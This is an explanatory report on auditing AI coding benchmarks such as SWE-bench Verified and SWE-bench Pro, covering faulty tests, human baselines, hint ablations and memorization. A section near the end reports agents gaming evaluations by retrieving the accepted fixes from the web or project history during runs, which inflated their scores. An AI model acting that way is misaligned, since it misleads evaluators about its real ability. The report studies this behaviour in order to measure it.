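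The method is least helpful for a shared ceiling. If every system fails a task, X doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined, so the method can't assess the 27 tasks that all of Bulut's runs failed. It can find tasks that leading systems fail and weaker ones pass, but a low correlation may only mean that the task needs an unusual skill. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and they did not test the method on agent tasks.

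### Rescoring on corrected tasks

Once the audit is complete, the evaluator can drop the faulty tasks, correct their tests or correct their instructions. Dropping them is simplest, but dropping failed tasks raises a system's score even if the tasks were sound. For example, a system that passes 396 of 500 tasks scores 79.2 percent, and dropping any 50 of its 104 failures raises its score to 88 percent.

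When Wang and colleagues dropped the tasks with major problems from SWE-bench Verified, the scores of the top two entries rose from 79.2 to 84.1 percent and were still tied. Dropping the tasks with minor problems as well raised both scores to 90.8 percent, so the leaders still failed about 9 percent of the tasks in which the auditor had found no fault.

Correcting the tests keeps the tasks in the benchmark and lets the evaluator regrade old submissions. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model relax only the unstated requirements in the flagged tasks. They accepted a new test only if the original code still failed it, the human fix passed, and patches that had passed before still passed. They then regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 entries. These patches had failed only the tests for the requested change, and 61 percent of them now passed.

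Relaxing any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Twenty-nine percent of the patches that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. Most of these newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected had missed a related case that the original test rightly covered.

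The corrections would add 33 to 60 tasks to each entry's score, compared with two to six from the forced changes. The two leaders would rise from 396 tasks to 437 and 434, or about 87 percent. These gains are upper limits, because some relaxed tests are too loose. The pylint-4661 issue is a request for the program to follow a standard for storing data in one folder, but the original test requires a different folder. All of the top 30 entries failed the original test and pass the relaxed one, which would also accept a wrong answer such as `/tmp/pylint`.

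Correcting the instructions requires new runs, because the agents must see the missing information. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues left almost all the hidden tests unchanged, added missing requirements to the instructions and discarded tasks they could not repair this way. When engineers revised an instruction after a flag, another engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed.

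In all, they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 156, the tests contradicted the instructions or went beyond them, and in 247 the main change was to the grading setup or container. Another 56 had faults that made them too easy, and the remaining 21 had no confirmed fault. Many of the grading changes only narrowed the set of tests the grader ran, so 480 is not a count of wrongly graded tasks.

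On the corrected benchmark, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4 percent of tasks, and every task was solved by at least one system. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had defeated every system tested before the repairs, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. If every system failed a task before the repair and every frontier system solves it afterward, the task was not too hard for those frontier systems. Having an engineer work from the text alone is not a sufficient test of the new instructions, because they might give away the solution. The evaluator also has to check the text for answers, and Dan and colleagues removed such hints from 18 tasks.

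A corrected benchmark can still have a shared ceiling. On CORE-Bench v1.1, the best system solved every task and several others reached 97.4 percent, so the leaders' scores are close because few failures are left. If scores stay well below 100 percent after careful corrections, both those that raise scores and those that lower them, most of the remaining failures are on clear, fairly graded tasks. Those tasks may be hard, or the models may share a weakness, and auditors cannot tell which by reading the tests.

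## Testing whether the remaining tasks are hard

Evidence that the remaining tasks are hard has to come from tests that could have shown they aren't. An evaluator can compare failures with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI results, ask qualified people to attempt the unsolved tasks, give agents one missing piece of a solution, or run easier and harder versions of the same task.

### Failure rates and human working time

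If difficulty causes the failures, agents should fail more often on tasks that take skilled people longer. The measure of difficulty must not come from the agents' results, because a task that every system fails would then count as hard by definition.

METR's time horizon is the best-known example of this comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of their successful attempts. METR then fits a curve for each model:

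log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model solves a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. The 50 percent time horizon is the t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β) minutes. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives a 77 percent chance of success on a 30-minute task and 23 percent on an eight-hour task. If β were zero, the model would do equally well on tasks of every length, and human time would not explain its failures.

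Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. A flexible curve shared by all the models predicted held-out results better than the original straight line in log₂(t), where t is the time a human takes to complete the task. Human time predicted failure well overall but was almost useless between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

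Human time also explains little about why a model fails one task and solves another of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If each of these tasks had a 50 percent chance of success, only about 3 percent would give the same result in all six runs. The tasks that GPT-5 never solved must therefore differ from the others in something besides length. They may require a skill the model lacks, or they may be faulty, so they are good candidates for an audit.

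A weak relationship with human time does not show that tasks are faulty, since time may be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found a weak relationship, METR's own test on video understanding and another group's test on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR could not obtain a valid measurement for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that there are few long tasks and that they rely on such estimates more often. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

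The calculation also leaves out failed human attempts. If one person out of four solves a task in two hours, its human time is two hours, which understates how hard people found it. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failures, the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. The estimated doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

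METR extended the measurement in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that depend on judgment and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are difficult for reasons that the time people take may not capture.

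Even a strong correlation between human completion time and failure could have causes other than difficulty. Longer tasks use more of an agent's budget, and they tend to have more requirements that a test can check incorrectly. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with looser budget limits and without the faulty tasks. If failures still rise with human time, difficulty becomes the more likely cause.

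### The effort ratings on SWE-bench Verified

Liu and colleagues use this kind of comparison to argue that faults are not the main reason the leading systems fail the same tasks. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, software developers estimated how long each fix would take. Of the 285 tasks that all of the top ten entries solved, the developers rated 49 percent at under 15 minutes and none at over four hours. Of the 51 tasks that none of the ten solved, they rated 14 percent at under 15 minutes and 33 percent at over an hour. Tasks with mixed results fell in between. The developers made these estimates before any of the systems existed, and Liu and colleagues argue that faults would not produce this ordering.

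OpenAI gives the totals for the whole benchmark, which make it possible to calculate how often tasks with each rating defeated all ten systems:

| Estimated time for the fix | Tasks in the benchmark | Failed by all of the top ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 7 | 4% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 27 | 10% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 17 | 38% |

The share of tasks that every leading system failed was about ten times as high in the longest group as in the shortest. If faults unrelated to effort had caused all 51 shared failures, about 20 of the tasks would be rated under 15 minutes and about 5 over an hour. The actual numbers are 7 and 17, so such faults are very unlikely to explain all 51 failures.

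A mixture of hard and faulty tasks fits the ratings well, though. If faults are equally common at every level of effort, about 39 percent of the faulty tasks would have ratings under 15 minutes, as in the benchmark as a whole. If all seven of the short tasks are faulty, about 18 of the 51 tasks would be faulty (7/0.39). The other 33 would be hard, and about 15 of them would have ratings over an hour. Faults would then account for about a third of the shared failures, and the ratings would still show the pattern that Liu and colleagues found.

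The number of faulty tasks could be higher still if faults are more common in long tasks. A large fix often comes with many tests, any of which may check for something the issue does not mention. In the extreme case, all 51 tasks could be faulty and still have high effort ratings.

The ratings can't show whether a task's tests are too strict, because OpenAI told the developers to assume that each task was sound. A task like pylint-4551, whose tests require a function name that appears nowhere in the issue, would get the same rating if its tests were fair. The estimates are also for an engineer who can work out the solution, so they measure the effort of a successful fix, not the chance of finding one.

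Some evidence suggests that faults occur at every level of effort. When OpenAI filtered the original SWE-bench to create the Verified version, agents' scores rose within effort categories, most clearly in the two shortest. OpenAI took this as a sign that the filter had removed impossible tasks throughout the range, rather than just difficult ones.

OpenAI's 2026 audit led to the opposite interpretation of the remaining failures because it found faults in 59 percent of the tasks that o3 often failed. If the same share of the 51 shared failures were faulty, that would be about 30 tasks. Based on the ratings, at most 18 could be faulty if faults are unrelated to effort, but 30 is possible if long tasks have more faults. The two groups of tasks also differ, so the 59 percent may not apply to the shared failures.

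A task can be both hard and faulty, and neither analysis separates the two. Liu and colleagues take the test results as given, while OpenAI's audit does not measure how often agents would fail the faulty tasks if the tests were fair. An evaluator could resolve much of the disagreement by auditing all 51 unsolved tasks and a control sample of solved ones, excluding the faulty tasks, and comparing the effort ratings of the two groups. If the unsolved tasks still had much higher ratings, the argument that they are hard would no longer depend on assumptions about which tasks are faulty.

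### People attempting the unsolved tasks

A qualified person can check whether a task is possible by attempting it with the same information, tools and time limit as the agents, and with the same grader. If the person passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one solution reached from the instructions alone.

The human fixes in SWE-bench do not meet this standard. The developers who wrote them could discuss the problem with other developers, and the hidden tests come from the same code change as the fix. OpenAI expects that a typical software engineer would not solve all of the tasks.

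MDGYM, the benchmark of molecular simulations, has a better human comparison. Kumar and colleagues asked five graduate students who work with such simulations to reproduce ten simulations each. The students had the problem descriptions and the same structure and topology files as the agents. All 95 quantities they calculated matched the reference values within the benchmark's tolerance for agents. The best agent solved 69 percent of the easy problems and 30 percent of the medium and hard ones.

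If the students' 50 problems were a random sample of the benchmark, we could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 6 percent of its problems were unsolvable or wrongly graded. Most of the agents' failures must then be on problems that people in the field can solve. The students' results are stronger evidence than the effort ratings on SWE-bench Verified because they also test the grader. Time does not seem to be the main obstacle for the agents, though the students may have had more of it. Doubling the limit from 300 to 600 seconds on 50 problems improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance by only 4 percent.

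To test a shared ceiling, it is best to give people the tasks that no system has solved, because a cross-section of the benchmark may include few of them. In METR's data, for example, some tasks have no measured human time because too few people succeeded, so those tasks have the weakest evidence that anyone can solve them under the same conditions as the agents.

Human failures are harder to interpret than successes. In an experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people tried to reproduce the results of research papers, either alone or with an AI agent. A fifth of those working alone reached the three-hour limit before finishing, while everyone with an agent finished. A timeout is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible. Several people should attempt each task. If a qualified person has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, four people working independently will all fail about 6 percent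 of the time. The evaluator should record why each attempt failed, and if the grader rejected human work that looks correct, the task should go back to the auditors.

### Supplying one missing piece

An agent that fixes a bug has to find the faulty code, decide what to change, make the change and check it. To learn which step is hard, the evaluator can supply the correct result of one step and leave the rest to the agent. Researchers call this a hint or oracle ablation. An invented experiment on 40 tasks that a system failed might give these results:

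| What the agent receives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4 |
| A working software environment | 5 |
| The name of the faulty file | 6 |
| A correct plan for the fix | 24 |

The runs with no hint are necessary because some failed tasks will pass on a second attempt by luck. The environment and file name hints make almost no difference compared with those runs, but the plan lets the system solve 20 more tasks. Deciding how to fix the bug is the main difficulty for this system. The fixes for the 16 tasks it still fails may be hard to implement, or the grader may reject correct work.

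Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on 50 MDGYM problems. They gave agents the output of a correct simulation and asked them only to calculate the required quantities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 72 percent of the problems. When they also had to run the simulation, Sonnet solved 20 percent and DeepSeek 44 percent. If the simulation and the calculation succeed independently, Sonnet gets the simulation right about 28 percent of the time (20/72) and DeepSeek about 61 percent (44/72). The models are equally good at the calculation, so the difference between them comes from the simulation. The calculation is also difficult, since each model failed more than a quarter of the problems even with correct output.

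A lack of factual knowledge probably doesn't explain these failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered 88 percent of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about simulation commands and concepts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that agents know the individual commands but often fail to combine them into a consistent simulation.

Researchers can also use run logs to find where agents stop. With LAMMPS, one of the two simulation programs in the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the setup stage in 92 percent of runs but the main simulation in only 46 percent. With the other program, GROMACS, it completed the main simulation in 87 percent of runs. Many of its GROMACS answers were still wrong, so an agent that completes a stage hasn't necessarily done it correctly, and logs can't fully replace the experiment with supplied output.

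On coding tasks, giving a model the name of the faulty file as a hint may help less than one would expect. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models identified this file from the issue text alone in 76 percent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, against 53 percent for unfamiliar projects. The models may remember the benchmark's projects from training. If so, they already have the information in the hint, and the evaluator would need new projects to measure how hard it is to locate a bug.

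A hint can also make up for a fault in the task, as when Dan and colleagues added missing requirements to SWE-bench Pro's instructions. Before treating a successful hint as evidence of difficulty, the evaluator has to check that a competent person could have worked out the hint from the original task. A hint that names the faulty file passes this check because an agent can find the file by reading the code, whereas an arbitrary function name that the developers chose later can't be deduced.

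### Easier and harder versions of the same task

The evaluator can also vary how demanding a task is, for example by requiring more steps or providing less information, while keeping the question and the grader the same. If difficulty causes the failures, the success rate should fall gradually. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, will complete 77 percent of five-step tasks, 60 percent of ten-step tasks and 36 percent of twenty-step tasks. If every system instead dropped from 60 percent at ten steps to zero at eleven, a limit in the test conditions would be a more plausible explanation.

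Averages can hide such drops. Each task may have its own point at which every system suddenly fails, and if those points are spread out, the average will still decline smoothly. The evaluator should therefore also look at the results for individual tasks.

CORE-Bench has 45 tasks at three levels: Easy, Medium and Hard. The questions are identical at each level, as Nadgir and colleagues explain, but agents receive less information as the level rises. At the Hard level, agents get the paper's code, data and README file, but no script for running the code and no Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building the software environment.

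Comparing an agent's results across levels therefore also tests whether it needs the information that the harder levels withhold. If it legitimately answers a question at the Medium level but repeatedly fails it at the Hard level, the question and the stored answer are probably sound, and the agent could not manage without the withheld information. But that information may be impossible to recover. For example, if the published result depends on a package version specified only in the withheld instructions, every agent could fail at the Hard level, however capable.

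The early scores on the Hard level are now only of historical interest, because some of the original failures came from faulty tasks and later systems overcame the rest.

MDGYM's difficulty levels are a less direct test because each level contains different problems. Kumar and colleagues assigned the levels before running any agents, so the levels don't depend on AI results. Medium problems need substantial analysis of the simulation's output, while hard ones need specialised simulations or curve fitting. These are partly different skills, which may be why the best agent scored 30 percent on both. The effect of the levels also depends on the software. Success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fell from easy to hard problems by 14 to 33 points with LAMMPS and, with one exception, by 57 to 73 points with GROMACS.

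### Difficulty for current models and inherent difficulty

Agents' failures show at most that a task is hard for particular models with a given scaffold and budget. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a time horizon of 4 minutes, so most tasks that take people several hours were too hard for it. Current models solve many of them. Anyone who attributes a shared ceiling to task difficulty should therefore name the systems and the date.

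The claim that a task is inherently difficult, meaning hard for any solver, is stronger and needs evidence beyond the models' results. Human performance is the most practical source of that evidence. Most agents fail the simulation problems in MDGYM, but graduate students can solve them, so much of the difficulty comes from the limitations of today's models. If skilled people also needed many hours and often failed under a fair grader, the difficulty would be less specific to AI.

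Human effort is an imperfect guide to what a task requires. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR, partly because they can often write in one attempt code that a person would build up in stages. A task that takes people a long time may therefore need only a few steps from a model, and later systems may be able to complete even a task that defeats most experts.

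## A worked case: the SWE-bench Verified plateau and its end

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly a judgment about unsolved tasks can go out of date. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI reported faulty tests and contamination in the benchmark and stopped publishing scores on it. Only the faulty tests could explain a plateau, since contamination raises scores. OpenAI's audit found roughly 82 faulty tasks, which would limit the highest score without contamination to 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score.

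Six weeks later, a new model passed that level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 93.9 percent, averaged over five runs, compared with 80.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the evaluation company Vals AI (2026, *SWE-bench Verified*) measured that model's score at 95.0 percent. By 1 September, the three highest scores in Vals AI's tests were 97.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, 96.4 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By then, seven models from five developers had scored at least 95 percent.

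### Checking the scaffold and the old failures

Nearly all the models in Vals AI's tests ran in mini-SWE-agent, so a new scaffold did not end the plateau. Thirteen models scored between 76 and 79 percent in that scaffold. Claude Opus scored 76.4 percent with version 4.5, 78.2 with 4.6, 82.0 with 4.7, 88.6 with 4.8 and 97.0 with 5. A time limit or grader fault that stopped every system near 80 percent would have stopped the later models too, unless Vals AI changed its setup between runs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored lower in their developers' own products than in mini-SWE-agent. Opus 4.8 scored 85.8 percent in Claude Code, compared with 88.6 in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.4 percent in Codex, compared with 82.6.

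Faulty tests can't account for all the failures at the old plateau either. GPT-5.2 failed 121 tasks in Vals AI's run, but OpenAI's audit found only 82 faulty ones. If those 82 include the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved for OpenAI, and the model solved them again for Vals AI, then at most 51 of its failures were on tasks found faulty in the audit, and at least 70 were on other tasks.

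Vals AI also breaks down the scores by the estimated time a human developer would need for each fix. The table gives average failure rates for three leading models from the old plateau (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and for the three leaders in September.

| Estimated time for the fix | Tasks | Old leaders' failures | New leaders' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 11% | 3% |
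| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 24% | 4% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 56% | 4% |

The old leaders failed long tasks five times as often as short ones, as expected if difficulty caused many of their failures. The new leaders' failure rate hardly changes with estimated time. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 passed all 45 of the longest tasks, including the 17 that none of the top ten entries in Liu and colleagues' data had solved.

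Greater ability would produce this change, but so could memory, because a model that remembers a fix doesn't need the hours of work a person would spend finding it.

### How many supposedly impossible tasks the new models passed

Vals AI used all 500 tasks, so Claude Opus 5's score of 97 percent means that it passed 485 and failed 15. Even if all 15 failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed the other 67. By the same subtraction, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 passed at least 64 of the faulty tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 63. The three models had 52 failures in total, so there must be at least 30 faulty tasks that all three passed.

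These are minimums. If Opus 5 failed faulty tasks no more often than others, it passed about 80 of the 82.

Bulut gives a second list of apparently impossible tasks, the 27 that none of 166 public runs solved. Opus 5 must have passed at least 12 of them. Neither list marked a real limit on scores, whatever explains these passes.

OpenAI had described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible "even for the most capable model or human". There are several ways in which a model could have passed them anyway:

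- It may do more thorough work. In sympy-18199, an agent that examines the whole function could find and fix the two bugs that the issue leaves out.
- It may infer what the tests require from the surrounding code. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating `get_annotation`, the function that the pylint-4551 tests import.
- It may remember the fix, the tests or a later version of the software.
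- The reviewers may have been too strict, and some of the tests may be fair to a careful developer.

The type of fault helps to separate these explanations. An agent can pass tests that cover too much by being thorough, but it can't work out an arbitrary name that way. Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 have tests that enforce a particular implementation, and Opus 5 must have passed at least 34 of those. Good guesses could explain some of these passes, but they become a less likely explanation as the number of arbitrary details grows. OpenAI has not reported how many of the 49 tasks depend on arbitrary details and how many depend on details an agent could work out.

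### Evidence that models remember the answers

In OpenAI's clearest example of outside knowledge in a normal run, GPT-5.2 had learned about the `edit_only` parameter from Django's release notes. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had "maybe" added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A developer who uses Django could know this too, but the model still had information that the task did not provide.

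OpenAI then tested how much models from three developers could recall about the tasks. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the issue, the human fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information the answers contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away.

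All three models recalled some answers. Given a short piece of the issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition the developers had added to Django's login code. Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the changed part of Astropy, an astronomy library. Gemini produced the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change from a task's ID alone.

This shows that the models were trained on some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores, because a model can memorize a small fix that it could also have worked out. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model recalled.

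*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured such shares for other models. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that could not see the code, and checked its replies for details it had not yet been given. Every model showed signs of memory on more than 65 percent of the tasks. That figure includes cases where a model named an affected file or function, which it might have known from general knowledge of a well-known project. On more than 18 percent of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests.

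Chen and colleagues also tested how much familiarity contributes to the score. They disguised the projects without changing the bugs or the tests' requirements. They reworded the issue, replaced names throughout the project (for example, Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`), reordered functions and rewrote code near the bug.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
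| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memory | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Changing the names had the largest effect. Alone, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points. The agents used most of their additional actions to search and read the code. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

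The disguise might simply make tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.3 percent with and without the disguise. This control is weak because the model solved only 19 tasks in each condition. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar drop on the new tasks would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

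Part of the loss may also have come from the 250-action limit, because the disguise more than doubled the average number of actions DeepSeek-v4-Flash took. The drops therefore measure how much a model depends on familiar names, which is broader than memory of the answers. The four models are also much weaker than those scoring near 97 percent, so the size of the effect may be different for those models.

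### Anthropic's memorization analysis

Anthropic looked for memorized solutions among Claude Mythos Preview's results. A Claude model compared each submitted patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or a distinctive comment from the original, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A separate check searched for copied comments.

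Anthropic removed a task from the comparison if either check flagged any attempt at it by any model. It then calculated the scores on the remaining tasks and repeated this at every possible threshold. At its reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks in each of the three SWE-bench versions Anthropic examined. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified is 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 points remained. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

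But a lead can survive this filter even if memory explains all of it, provided that the auditor misses enough memorized tasks. Suppose that Opus 4.6 passes 404 tasks, and Mythos Preview passes the same 404 plus 66 more that it solves only from memory. Suppose the auditor flags 35 percent of those 66 tasks and 10 percent of all the others. The filter then removes 13 percent of the benchmark, and the lead falls from 13.2 to 9.9 points. Both results fit what Anthropic reported, even though the newer model in this example has no additional ability.

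The example also reproduces a pattern Anthropic noticed. As the flagged tasks are added back, Opus 4.6's score falls from 84 to 81 percent while Mythos Preview's stays at about 94 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder flagged tasks.

The audit's result depends on how many memorized solutions the auditor catches. Anthropic describes the threshold as deliberately sensitive, but it does not report testing the auditor on solutions known to be memorized. Resemblance to the human fix is also a poor sign of memorization in cases like `edit_only`. A model that remembers the name of a required parameter can write the rest of the code itself, and the patch may not resemble the original.

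Other results in the system card are better evidence of greater ability. Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, against 42.3 percent for Opus 4.6. The contest took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the solutions. Anthropic also reports gains on internal coding benchmarks that are absent from any training data. These results make it unlikely that memorization explains the whole improvement, but they can't show how many of the additional SWE-bench passes came from it.

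### Finding the answer during the run

A model that doesn't remember a fix may be able to look it up. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes Cursor's tests, in which a model reviewed the logs of 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro without access to the pass or fail results. In 57 percent of the runs, the agent had found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web. In 9 percent, it had searched the project's stored history for the later fix. The agent had retrieved the solution in 63 percent of the successful runs.

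Cursor then repeated the tests without project history or open internet access on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 Max | Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
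| GPT-5.5, highest effort tested | Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The difference for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro was also under one point. On the Multilingual benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but 6.0 points higher with restricted access, so most of the apparent progress depended on access to the answers.

However, a model that copies a fix doesn't always need it. Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the solution in about 400 of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, but its score fell by only about 100 tasks when it lost access to the solutions. It could apparently solve the other 300 or so without looking up the fix, although memory may have helped with some. Jain also found that copying increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

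Agents also copy answers on SWE-bench Verified, as they did in Liu and Han's early runs. After Liu and Han closed the network, Claude Opus 5.5 still solved about 92 to 94 percent of 436 tasks, depending on the scaffold. So a model can score far above 80 percent on most of the benchmark without looking anything up. The other 64 tasks may include many of the faulty ones, so this result doesn't show how a closed network would affect a score of 97 percent on the full set. Vals AI ran its tests in isolated cloud sandboxes but doesn't say whether the agents could reach the internet.

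### The same rise on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro went through a similar change in less time. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the leading models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, solved about 23 percent of its tasks when they were solving over 70 percent of SWE-bench Verified. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 77.8 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for Opus 4.6. OpenAI reports a rise from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

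OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, partly because its contamination test found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after judging about 30 percent of the tasks broken. As on SWE-bench Verified, scores had not stayed below the maximum possible if models failed every broken task.

Later work on SWE-bench Pro separates some of the causes. Cursor found that closing the network lowers scores. Dan and colleagues cite another corrected version of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Repairing the tasks raises scores. With both changes, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the version that Dan and colleagues released, so neither copying during the run nor faulty tasks can explain that result. Memory remains a possible explanation,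 since the projects and their fixes are older than the models.

Their results also allow a comparison with SWE-bench Verified, because Vals AI tested many of the same models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Corrected SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% | 97.5% |
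| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 93.2% |
| Inkling | 77.6% | 89.9% |

The last three models remain near the old plateau on SWE-bench Verified, but they solve most of the corrected Pro tasks. The instructions for those tasks state the names and behavior that the tests require, while the issues in SWE-bench Verified often leave them out. The last three models may be capable of most of the programming but miss unstated requirements, which the first five infer or recall.

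That reading is tentative. Vals AI mostly used default settings, while Dan and colleagues ran the models at high effort and some of them in different scaffolds. The last three models may also be weaker at hard tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed about half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated to take more than an hour.

### The cluster near 97 percent

Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 485, 482 and 481 tasks. McNemar's test could not find a significant difference between any two of them, whatever their task-by-task results. The largest gap is four tasks, and even if the leader passed every task the other model passed, the 4-to-0 split would give p = 0.125.

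This cluster is weak evidence of a new limit. Opus 5 failed four of the tasks estimated to take over an hour, and DeepSeek passed all of those, so there are at most 11 tasks that all three models failed. Together the three passed at least 489 of the 500 tasks, or 97.8 percent. The remaining failures could come from faulty tests, hard tasks or ordinary mistakes that would disappear in another run.

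The models in the cluster may still differ in capability. On the corrected SWE-bench Pro, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on 591 tasks. On the other 51, which Dan and colleagues selected as the hardest, GPT-6-Astra solved 46 and Gemini solved 30. SWE-bench Verified has too few difficult tasks left to reveal such a difference among its leaders. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

Task-by-task results for the new leaders would answer several of these questions. The public records Bulut analyzed include runs submitted as late as September 2026, but the best run scored 79.2 percent, so the records contain none of the systems that ended the plateau. With results for the three leaders, an evaluator would have at most 52 failed tasks to inspect, and repeat runs would show which failures were accidental.

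The run logs matter as much as the results, because a pass looks the same in the outcome matrix whether the agent derived the fix, remembered it or downloaded it. Logs can show whether the agent found a required name in nearby code or used it without any visible source. They may also help compare models whose scores no longer differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used logs of correctly solved easy tasks to predict how well models would do on harder ones, and found that the logs contain information about ability that is missing from the scores.

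An evaluator could test whether a model inferred a hidden requirement or remembered it by changing the requirement. In the pylint task, the tests could import a function called `get_type_hint` instead of `get_annotation`, with the issue left unchanged. A model that guesses sensible names should sometimes pass either version, while one that remembers the original fix should pass only the original version. The new name would have to be as natural a guess as the old one. Several developers could check this by proposing names without seeing either.

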